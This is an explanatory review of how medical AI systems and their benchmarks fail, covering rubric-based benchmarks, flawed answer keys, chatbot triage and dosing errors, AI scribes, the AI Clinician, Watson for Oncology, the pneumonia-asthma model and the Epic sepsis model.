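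*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores fall when an answer becomes dangerous. The study used 500 HealthBench conversations and two other benchmarks with rubrics, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. OpenAI's o3 answered each question, and a second model inserted a single error into a copy of the answer, changing nothing else. The researchers defined 13 types of error and used a type only if two further models agreed that it suited the answer. Software limited how much of the text could change, and another model confirmed that the error was present and could affect diagnosis or treatment. Both versions were then scored with the benchmark's own rubric.

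In this study, the original answer scored higher than the altered one in 31.1% of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs. The two answers scored the same in 57.7% of pairs, meaning the rubric missed the error, and the altered answer scored higher in 11.2%. Ties were even more common on LiveMedBench (76.6%) and HealthBench Professional (89.2%).

The table shows nine of the 13 types.

| Inserted error | HealthBench: win | HealthBench: tie | HealthBench: loss | LiveMedBench: win | HealthBench Professional: win |
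|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 35.9% | 10.2% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 38.0% | 14.2% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| Over-triage | 46.6% | 41.8% | 11.6% | 24.2% | 7.3% |
| Missing step | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 9.6% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 12.1% |
| Wrong dose or schedule | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 8.9% | 3.6% |
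| Made-up evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Wrong numerical cut-off | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 11.5% | 5.8% |

HealthBench rubrics caught most cases of under-triage but only about a fifth of the dosage errors. Some of those catches were probably luck, since the answer with the wrong dose scored higher in 11.6% of pairs. The researchers could not distinguish dosage-error detection from chance on any of the three benchmarks.

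The difference comes from what the doctors could foresee when they wrote the rubrics. If a user describes chest pain, an obvious criterion is whether the answer conveys the right urgency, and an answer that advises waiting fails it. Dose errors are harder to anticipate, because an answer can mention any of several drugs, each with its own dose and schedule. Suppose a rubric gives points for recommending paracetamol, asking about liver disease and suggesting a doctor's visit if the fever lasts. An answer that does all three gets full marks even if it gives ten times the correct dose.

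An earlier experiment in the same study supports this explanation. The researchers removed every criterion that checked a specific fact from a set of detailed rubrics, then tested the rubrics on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers. Among the hardest pairs, ties between the correct and false answers rose from 3.6% to 39%. The number of criteria may matter too. HealthBench averages 11.45 per question, but HealthBench Professional averages only 2.16, which may be why it also missed most under-triage.

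The errors were inserted artificially, and nobody had checked that the original answers were free of mistakes. But most of the inserted errors were serious. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, examined a sample of 117 HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment, and they agreed strongly about wrong doses. Some developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training, where an error that no criterion covers doesn't lower the model's reward.

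### Wrong reference answers

A benchmark's reference answers can also be wrong. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a language model can read a description of a patient and calculate one of 55 medical scores or values. Older language models helped produce its reference answers. GPT-3.5 matched patients to questions, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and scripts did the calculations.

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) recalculated the 1,047 test answers with a newer model that could search the web and run code. They ran it five times on each question and generally accepted a result only if at least four runs agreed. This gave high-confidence answers for 887 questions. For 220 of these, the original answer differed from the new one by more than 5%. Another 66 questions had no valid answer because information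 was missing or the calculation didn't suit the patient. At least 27% of the test answers were therefore probably wrong or impossible to calculate.

The original pipeline made several kinds of mistake. In one case, GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, a different blood protein, and extracted a value no living person could have. A script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted one component twice. One question required a correction for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

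Three doctors then worked through 50 questions, in most cases without seeing either answer. The doctor's answer matched the original one on 10 questions and the recalculated one on 37. The researchers had picked these questions because the two answers differed so much, so the original key is far more reliable overall than it was on these 50. Only one doctor reviewed each question, and doctors make calculation errors too.

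A second audit, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), found over 20 errors in the benchmark's software, including wrong numbers in formulas and typos that set part of a score to zero without warning. It also argues that the benchmark mainly tests whether a model remembers formulas and can do arithmetic, whereas doctors look the formulas up.

A wrong answer key usually makes a good model look worse. Recent models scored 16 to 23 points lower when Ye and colleagues graded them against the original answers instead of the corrected ones. But a model looks better than it is if its mistakes match the errors in the key. This is a particular risk when a language model writes the key and the model being tested was trained on much of the same text.

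The errors do more lasting damage when developers train on benchmark answers. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 questions. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones. On the 50 questions that doctors had answered, both copies scored 28% before training. Afterward, the copy trained on the original answers scored 38.4% and the other scored 51.9%.

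| Test | Trained on original answers | Trained on recalculated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 disputed questions, graded against doctors' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 test questions, graded against recalculated answers | 62.6% | 71.4% |

On three other medical test sets, the advantage was only about one point. The larger gap comes from questions on which the two answer keys disagreed most, and the second comparison favours the copy trained on recalculated answers because the same method produced the test's answer key. The experiment still shows that flawed reference answers can produce a flawed model. It used one small model, so the effect on larger ones is unknown.

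### An independent test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026, after developing it alongside the benchmark HealthBench. HealthBench includes emergencies, but its overall score combines them with many other subjects. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.61 on the questions that Farrow and colleagues sampled, in line with OpenAI's published results. Such a score does not show how often a chatbot would tell someone with an emergency to wait.

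*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results and examination findings. Each of these 60 descriptions had 16 variants, which changed details such as the patient's race and sex or a relative's opinion. Three doctors had decided which of four levels of urgency were correct, and ChatGPT Health had to choose one.

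For half of the descriptions, only one level was right. On these, the results were as follows.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% |

In 33 of the 64 emergency responses, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The overall accuracy of about 66% doesn't separate dangerous delays like these from unnecessary appointments. For patients who could have stayed at home, most of the errors were unnecessary appointments, and the chatbot sent none of these patients to an emergency department.

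The 64 responses came from four descriptions of two conditions: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In that case, the chatbot's output described rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. A further test with stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery produced no under-triage in 128 responses. If these were 128 independent cases, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 2.3%. But they cover four conditions, and with four independent cases the upper limit would be 53%. A reviewer quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) similarly objected that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if the variations hardly affect the output.

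The cause of these failures is unknown. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that very mild and very serious cases may be underrepresented in the training data. They added this explanation after another reviewer proposed it, but neither they nor the reviewer examined the training data.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design doesn't reflect typical health conversations in ChatGPT and gives a misleading picture of its performance. The company also told Medical Economics that the chatbot is meant for longer conversations, in which users can answer follow-up questions. The test forbade such questions and required a single choice.

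*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the format matters. It tested six other models on the same 60 descriptions, without the 16 variants, in several formats. The first column of figures below covers only the four emergency descriptions.

| Format | Emergencies under-triaged | Accuracy on all 60 descriptions |
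|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, choice of four levels | 17% | 81.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, choice of four levels | 21% | 84.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, free answer | 50% | 78.7% |

Apparent under-triage was more common in free answers, the opposite of what OpenAI's objection would suggest. However, every free answer marked as under-triage recommended same-day care, which the scoring counted as the 24–48 hour level. Many also told the patient to seek more urgent care if certain signs appeared. In a separate experiment with a newly written asthma case, one model chose the emergency department in 0 of 25 attempts when it had to select a letter and in 25 of 25 when it could answer freely.

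Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region, so their results don't show that it's safe. In the original test, it responded dangerously to most variants of one asthma case, but the 52% isn't a reliable estimate of how often it under-triages emergencies in general.

### What benchmarks do measure

Benchmarks are good at finding common errors on the subjects they cover. If a model gets 5% of such questions wrong, it will make about 50 mistakes on a 1,000-question test. Benchmarks also let researchers compare models on identical questions and repeat one another's work. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could examine the effect of the format only because Ramaswamy and colleagues had published their cases. Even an imperfect answer key can help rank models if its errors lower each model's score by about the same amount.

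Some newer tests report dangerous errors separately. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* gave respiratory questions to three chatbots and recorded under-triage apart from overall accuracy. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases and 4 of the 50 high-risk ones. Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11 of those 50. Fifty cases is still a small sample, and even if the cases are independent, ChatGPT-5.5's true under-triage rate for high-risk cases could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 19%.

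Other studies check whether the test's format determines the result. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots recognised most psychiatric emergencies but tended to recommend more urgent care than necessary. The researchers ran the cases again without listing the four levels of urgency, asking only for a sentence of advice on what to do next and when. They also had a different model rewrite the patients' messages, in case the chatbots did better on text from a related model.

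Rubrics can improve too. When Farrow and colleagues added criteria that named each type of error, the rubrics caught 61.8% of wrong treatments and 90.6% of made-up evidence in a HealthBench sample. But they often flagged genuine studies as made up, especially recent ones. In another trial, the researchers used a program to check each claim in 380 tied pairs against web searches. It flagged the inserted error in about 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. No one independently checked those flags, so we don't know how many were right.

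*MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark for calculations in medical physics, tests whether a model notices mistakes as well as whether it can calculate. A program invents each case and computes the reference answer from the official rules, so no language model writes the answer key. The model then sees a colleague's completed worksheet, which contains a single planted error in half of the cases, and has to find the first wrong step and correct the result. In another version, it sees only the colleague's final number. Code can also be wrong, as the errors in MedCalc-Bench's scripts show. The model also has to take the patient's data as given, so if someone had entered a weight in pounds as kilograms, it could pass every part of the test and still approve the wrong dose.

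## What has gone wrong with drugs and doses?

An average can hide a dangerous dose. Suppose that dosing software serves 1,000 patients, and 5 of them get 2.2 times the right dose because someone entered their weight in pounds as kilograms. The other 995 get exactly the right dose. The average dose is then (995 × 1 + 5 × 2.2) ÷ 1,000 = 1.006 times the right one, an error of 0.6%. Almost no drug would harm patients who took 0.6% too much, but a 2.2-fold overdose can put someone on a ventilator. If 10 of the 995 instead got only 40% of their dose, the average error would be zero, because the shortfalls (10 × 0.6) would cancel the excesses (5 × 1.2).

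Researchers and auditors have found many errors in what AI systems advise or record about drugs, but they have rarely traced one to a particular flaw in the training data.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis often causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat this with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a program that learned doses through reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which series of decisions leads to the best result. A game-playing program can try a move and see what happens, but the AI Clinician could not experiment on patients, so it learned from records of how doctors had treated past intensive care patients.

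*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) describes the set-up, which most later sepsis studies copied. The developers cut each patient's stay into four-hour blocks. Each block contains a summary of the patient's measurements and a single treatment, made up of the total volume of fluid and the highest dose of vasopressor. The AI Clinician and later studies sort the fluid volume and the vasopressor dose into five levels each, which gives 25 possible treatments. The program gets a reward when a patient survives. It works backwards from the end of each stay to estimate how well patients in a given condition did after each treatment, then recommends the treatment with the best estimate.

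Komorowski and colleagues reported that, in a separate set of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doctors gave the doses the program would have chosen. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because patients with a straightforward illness could be more likely both to receive the standard doses and to survive.

### How four-hour blocks distort the record

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 75 at noon and 50 at one o'clock. A doctor starts a vasopressor a few minutes later, and the pressure is 72 at two and 75 at three. The average for the block is 68, above the usual target of 65, so the training data show a stable patient who received a powerful drug for no apparent reason.

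Developers can avoid this by pairing each treatment with the measurements from the block before it, but then the drop in blood pressure that made the doctor give the vasopressor looks like a result of the drug. The patient was stable before noon, so the data show a stable patient who received a vasopressor and had low blood pressure in the same block.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, checked how often this happens in the records of intensive care patients on insulin drips. They looked for pairs of events in which staff took a glucose reading and then changed the insulin rate. Sorting the data into blocks reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of these pairs, and longer blocks reversed more. Averaging also hid many episodes of very low or very high blood sugar.

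Critics raised a related objection to the AI Clinician soon after it appeared. Sun and Tang report that Jeter, Josef and colleagues argued in 2019 that four-hour blocks may be too coarse to capture rapid changes in a patient's body.

### Illness that the record leaves out

Doctors also base doses on things they don't record, such as how a patient looks. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have identical records, but 500 are visibly sicker. A high dose of a drug cuts deaths by a quarter, from 40% to 30% among the sicker patients and from 8% to 6% among the others. Doctors give the high dose to 400 of the sicker patients and 100 of the others.

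| | Sicker patients | Other patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High dose | 400 | 100 | 120 + 6 = 126 | 25.2% |
| Low dose | 100 | 400 | 40 + 32 = 72 | 14.4% |

A program trained on these records will estimate that the high dose increases deaths and recommend against it, although the dose would have saved lives in both groups. This error occurs even though every entry in the records is correct. Adding more records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

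Three of the AI Clinician's five developers (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal) acknowledged the general problem in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), which they helped write. The paper recommends that developers consider whether a program has access to all the variables that influenced the doctors' decisions.

### Do shorter time steps help?

Frost and colleagues tested how dividing records into time blocks affects treatment. They simulated 30 patients with type 1 diabetes, using software that US regulators accept as a substitute for animal studies. A program standing in for a competent doctor treated the patients at irregular intervals. The researchers then trained three learning methods on the records, either unchanged or converted to steps of ten minutes, two hours or four hours.

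When trained on four-hour blocks, all three methods did worse than the stand-in doctor whose records they learned from, and up to 60% worse than the same methods trained on unchanged records. The standard test on past data missed this because it used the same distorted blocks. It predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the methods achieved.

The experiment concerned insulin, not sepsis. The intervals between decisions were random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may exaggerate the harm.

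The effect looks much smaller in real sepsis records. Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours using 18,377 intensive care stays. Their score estimates the percentage of patients who would survive under a program's advice, and the doctors' own score was 94.09. With one of two training methods, one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, but the other method showed no such pattern. Even with the first method, the differences could be tiny. On test data in four-hour blocks, programs trained on one-, two- and four-hour steps scored 94.87, 94.87 and 94.92.

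One weakness of these scores is that they come from past records, as did the misleading predictions in the insulin experiment. They also depend on few patients, because a past stay provides evidence about a program only if the doctors' treatment resembled what the program would have advised. In a test set of roughly 2,750 stays, with data in one-hour steps, the useful sample for one program was about 48 stays by the best-known measure.

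A trial on patients would give stronger evidence, but such trials are rare. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies that trained programs in this way and found that 43 had converted their data to regular steps. Only three had tested their programs prospectively in people, and 45 had relied entirely on past data. The AI Clinician's training data could have been distorted in two known ways, but it remains uncertain how much this changed the doses it recommended.

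### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology was an IBM product of the 2010s that recommended cancer treatments. In July 2018, the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations and attributed them to the way the system was trained. IBM's engineers and doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it on a small number of invented cases rather than real patients' records, with the doctors' own treatment preferences as the right answers.

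In one case, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding and carries a warning against use in such patients. The cancer centre said it believed this was a test, not advice for a real patient. IBM said it had improved the system in response to customer feedback and new evidence.

Training on a few invented cases could lead to such advice. If 2% of lung cancer patients have severe bleeding, a random sample of 300 real patients would include about six of them. Doctors who invent 300 typical patients might not include any, and the system would then have no example of a lung cancer patient for whom bevacizumab was the wrong choice. But outsiders could not examine the training cases, so this explanation relies on IBM's internal account. IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022.

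### Wrong units and small changes of wording

Confusing milligrams with micrograms changes a dose a thousandfold. In Stanford University's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* (2025), the paediatrician Daniel Tawfik gives this as an example of a typing error people make in prescriptions. Language models can mix up units too. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations by language models, classes unit errors separately. In one of its examples, a model puts a creatinine of 134 µmol/L into a formula meant for mg/dL without converting it.

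For a 60-year-old man who weighs 70 kg, a common formula for kidney function gives 51 ml per minute if the model converts the creatinine to the right unit first and 0.6 if it doesn't. The lower result would mean that his kidneys had almost stopped working. Since doctors reduce the dose of many drugs when the kidneys are weak, he could get far too little medicine. In this example, the patient's data are correct and the error is in the model's calculation.

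Even a model trained on perfect prescriptions can make dangerous mistakes, because of how training measures error. Tawfik's colleague Mohsen Bayati points out that training barely penalises a model for changing a weekly dose to a daily one. In a twelve-word instruction, writing "daily" for "weekly" counts as one wrong word, the same as writing "pill" for "tablet". But patients with arthritis take the drug methotrexate once a week, and some have died after taking it every day.

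Bayati and colleagues at Amazon found that standard language models made more errors with Amazon Pharmacy's prescriptions than the rule-based software that pharmacies already used. They then built a system that combines a language model with pharmacy rules. Stanford University reports that it was significantly more accurate than either the standard models or the rule-based software.

### "Can I take another dose?"

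In October 2026, the company Doximity published research in which popular AI models got doses wrong, in some cases dangerously. Doximity's own dose-checking tool did better than the general models, according to *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026). This evidence is weak because Doximity was testing its product against its rivals, but university researchers have found similar errors.

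In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from the discussion site Reddit. Two people independently compared each question with the official instructions for the drug and decided whether the dose was allowed, prohibited or impossible to judge without more information. They agreed on 222 of the 230. Eight language models then answered each question five times, and each model's most common answer was used.

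| Model | Correct answers | Prohibited doses approved | Unclear questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8% | 24.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% |

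A program that always answered "no" would have scored 49.6%. GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-4o-mini had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini approved about 55 of the 114 prohibited doses and GPT-5.6-terra about 17. Most of GPT-5.6-terra's other mistakes on prohibited doses were answers that more information was needed. These are unhelpful, but they don't lead anyone to take too much.

In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. It had checked the total against the daily maximum of 4,000 mg but had not checked each dose against the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. Repeating the question is a poor safeguard against such errors, because the models were consistent even when they were wrong. On average, 80.5% to 93.6% of a model's five answers agreed.

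Kousar and colleagues also tried reminding the models to check the dose, the timing and any missing information. The models then approved fewer prohibited doses, but sometimes became less accurate overall. Giving them a sheet with the official limits improved accuracy, which suggests that they had not reliably learned or recalled those limits. Even with the sheet, they could overlook missing information, an error that incorrect drug facts in the training data can't explain.

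The study probably overstates the danger in some cases. The instructions for one strength of paracetamol set a daily limit of 3,000 mg, below the general maximum of 4,000 mg, so a model could approve a "prohibited" dose that many doctors would accept. Five of the eight models are also fairly small models that anyone can download, and larger models may do better.

### Opioid conversions

When doctors switch a patient from one opioid painkiller to another, they have to convert the dose, because the drugs differ greatly in strength. An overdose can stop the patient's breathing, and too low a dose leaves them in pain. Marton, Corpman and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on this task in *Prompt-engineering improves clinical safety of large language models for opioid equipotency conversion*. They described each invented patient in four wordings and also asked the models to convert random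 doses.

The strict standard allowed an answer between 0.85 and 1.15 times the reference dose, and the loose one allowed 0.6 to 1.7 times. If the correct dose is 6 mg, an answer of 10.2 mg meets the loose standard even though it is 70% too high. Without help, the models generally met the strict standard in only a small share of conversions.

For any given pair of drugs, each model kept using a similar wrong ratio, although the ratios differed widely between models. Arithmetic errors would vary more randomly, so each model seems to have learned its ratio, perhaps from texts that were wrong or that disagreed with the reference table. Learned ratios can't fully explain the wrong answers, though, because wording accounted for 76% of the variation in answers about the same patient. The study compared the models' answers with reference doses and not with their training texts, so the source of the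 ratios is unknown.

When the researchers added conversion tables to the question, more than half of the models converted most doses to morphine equivalents within the strict range. The study is an unreviewed preprint. Three of the five people who wrote it, including Marton, work at Google, which develops language models.

### Prescriptions for children

Language models might also help catch people's errors, but their results vary from test to test. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* tested whether GPT-5, GPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini could find mistakes in 60 children's prescriptions, in two languages. Accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%. All four were right in both languages on only 23 of the 60 prescriptions. GPT-4o, which had scored 100% in an earlier study of children's doses, scored 76.7% in English.

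Results are likely to vary when tests are short. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with 101 nurses on nine questions. A model that answers nine independent questions correctly could still have a true error rate as high as 28%.

Older studies found more alarming advice. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, clinicians assessed what four models recommended for seven patients on complicated combinations of drugs. They saw a potentially life-threatening recommendation in 57.1% of their assessments of Claude-2 and 16.3% of those of GPT-4. These judgments are partly subjective. In the three cases where any clinician saw such a danger in GPT-4's advice, most assessments did not mention one. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the figures are only of historical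 interest.

### AI scribes in Ontario

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's note. It typically turns speech into text and then uses a language model to summarise it. The software may transcribe a drug name incorrectly, or the language model may replace the name with one that seems more likely. The wrong name is then wrong data for the next doctor who reads the note, or for a dosing program that takes its input from the record. It could also end up in another model's training data.

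Ontario's purchasing agency approved 20 scribe systems for doctors. As part of the selection, it gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes each system produced. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) later examined the professionals' comments on the approved systems.

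| Problem in the notes | Systems (of 20) |
|---|---|
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented information, such as "no masses found" | 9 |
| Missing key details about mental health in at least one recording | 17 |
| Missing such details in both recordings | 6 |

Every approved system made at least one type of error. Systems could still win approval because the accuracy of their notes counted for only 20 of 530 points, or about 4%, and had no minimum score. A vendor needed 371 points in total, so one that scored zero for accuracy could pass with 73% of the remaining points.

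The systems may be even less accurate than the test suggests. Vendors produced the notes without assessors watching and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. But two recordings are too few to show how often a system gets a drug wrong in practice. Since all 20 systems processed the same recordings, a single unclear drug name might have caused all 12 errors.

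Critics of the audit, such as the healthcare consultant Will Falk, object that better generations of scribe software have appeared since the test (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). Falk also argues that every serious user expects doctors to review the notes, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. Ontario's government made a similar point about review, and officials said they had received no reports of patient harm from the roughly 5,000 doctors who use scribes.

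The absence of reports is only mildly reassuring. Doctors in Ontario are supposed to check the notes, but the software didn't have to make them confirm it. Someone also has to notice an error and connect it to the scribe before reporting it. Newer software may well be more accurate, but the approval process the auditor examined would have given a vendor little reason to prove it. A group of Ontario doctors who use scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified claims matters more than the errors in the notes.

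### Errors that patients found in England

In August 2026, Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, described similar errors from real consultations. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises its findings. In one case, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe left out "null", and the patient was told of a disease the test had not found.

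One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one with a similar name. Another recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking the antidepressant Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. A third left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. Patients often discovered such mistakes themselves. These cases show that scribe errors reach patients' records, but complaints alone can't show how common the errors are or whether one of the 27 scribes in use in England is worse than another.

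It is also unclear how closely anyone checks the software before doctors use it. The Ontario auditor reports that in April 2025 England's health service told its organisations to use only scribes registered with the UK medicines regulator as medical devices in the lowest risk class. Stanciuc writes that the regulator has not classified scribes as medical devices, which would leave them outside the rules that require evidence of safety before use.

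## How have models built on patient records missed warning signs?

Patient records show what doctors did as well as how ill their patients were. A model trained on them can rate patients as low risk when good treatment is the reason similar patients did well, or treat a doctor's suspicion as an early sign of disease. In several well-documented cases, a model or calculator gave low risk scores to people who were in danger, even though most entries in the records were correct.

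### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyses one of its datasets, in which 1,542 of 14,199 patients died. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUROC of 0.86 on another of its datasets. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds up the weights, reached 0.77.

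The project also tried a model made of written rules. It was less accurate than the neural networks, but people could read it, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. At the next project meeting, doctors said the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the data, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than other pneumonia patients.

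Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if they stayed at home, and 6% die in intensive care. The records contain only the 6% death rate, because these patients were sent to intensive care. That rate is correct for patients who will get intensive care, but the model was meant to help decide who could go home, and for that decision the risk is 20%. Testing the model can't reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in the test set also went to intensive care, so a model that predicted the higher risk would score worse.

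In the rule-based model, the error was a single line that anyone could question and delete. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and the researchers could correct it by changing the weight for asthma from negative to positive. A neural network has no single line or weight to correct, because it spreads the influence of asthma over many internal numbers that also serve other purposes. The researchers never saw the pattern in the networks, but assumed it was there because a less accurate method had found it in the same data.

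The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got intensive treatment and survived more often, a network could recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression to use on patients, despite its lower AUROC. No patient is known to have been harmed, because the networks never left the research stage.

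Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that is readable and accurate. For each fact about a patient, and for some pairs of facts, a graph shows how much each value raises or lowers the risk score. The model's AUROC on the old pneumonia data was 0.857, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and the much less readable random forests (0.846). The model learned the asthma pattern again, and its graphs showed two more suspicious patterns, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, got earlier or more intensive care, but had not confirmed it.

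A doctor can correct such a model by redrawing a graph. The scores are logarithms of odds, so if a patient's risk is 10% without the asthma graph and the graph subtracts 0.5 from the score, the risk falls to 6.3%. If the doctor redraws the graph to add 0.5 instead, the risk rises to 15.5%. The new value is only the doctor's estimate, because the records don't show what happens to asthma patients who stay at home.

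The graphs also showed a heart rate of 0 for 91% of the patients and no rates between 40 and 120, so whoever recorded the data had apparently entered every normal heart rate as 0. A person has to look at each graph to find such problems, which is feasible with 46 facts per patient. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with 3,956 facts per patient, but they did not try to examine all of it.

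### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes the patient record software that many US hospitals use. In 2018, it released a model that uses each patient's record to calculate a sepsis score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic trained the model on pooled data from three healthcare organisations and reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and published the results in 2021. The model's AUROC was 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of these patients had sepsis, so about one alert in eight was right. The model missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, giving it a sensitivity of 33%. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors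 had not given antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most. These patients made up 7% of all sepsis cases.

The two sets of figures differ partly because of how Epic labelled sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic then set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, said that Epic had therefore trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He thought this definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

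### How label leakage works

Another problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders antibiotics, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) and a measurement of lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. In the training data, these orders often go with the label "sepsis", so a model given them as inputs learns to raise the score when they appear.

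In a hypothetical case, a patient develops a fever at 9:00. At 10:00, a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The model runs again at 10:15 and raises an alert because the record now includes antibiotics. At 10:50, the patient's measurements meet the formal criteria for sepsis. A test that compares the alert with the criteria counts this as a correct prediction made 35 minutes in advance, but the doctor already suspected sepsis before the alert. If the doctor had missed the signs, the record would have contained no antibiotics, and the model might not have raised an alert.

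This kind of leakage is subtler than leakage from the billing codes that Ramadan and colleagues studied, which hospitals complete after discharge. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls the use of future data to predict past events a temporal leak. Developers can prevent temporal leaks by checking timestamps, but the 10:00 antibiotic order would pass that check because it was already in the record at 10:15.

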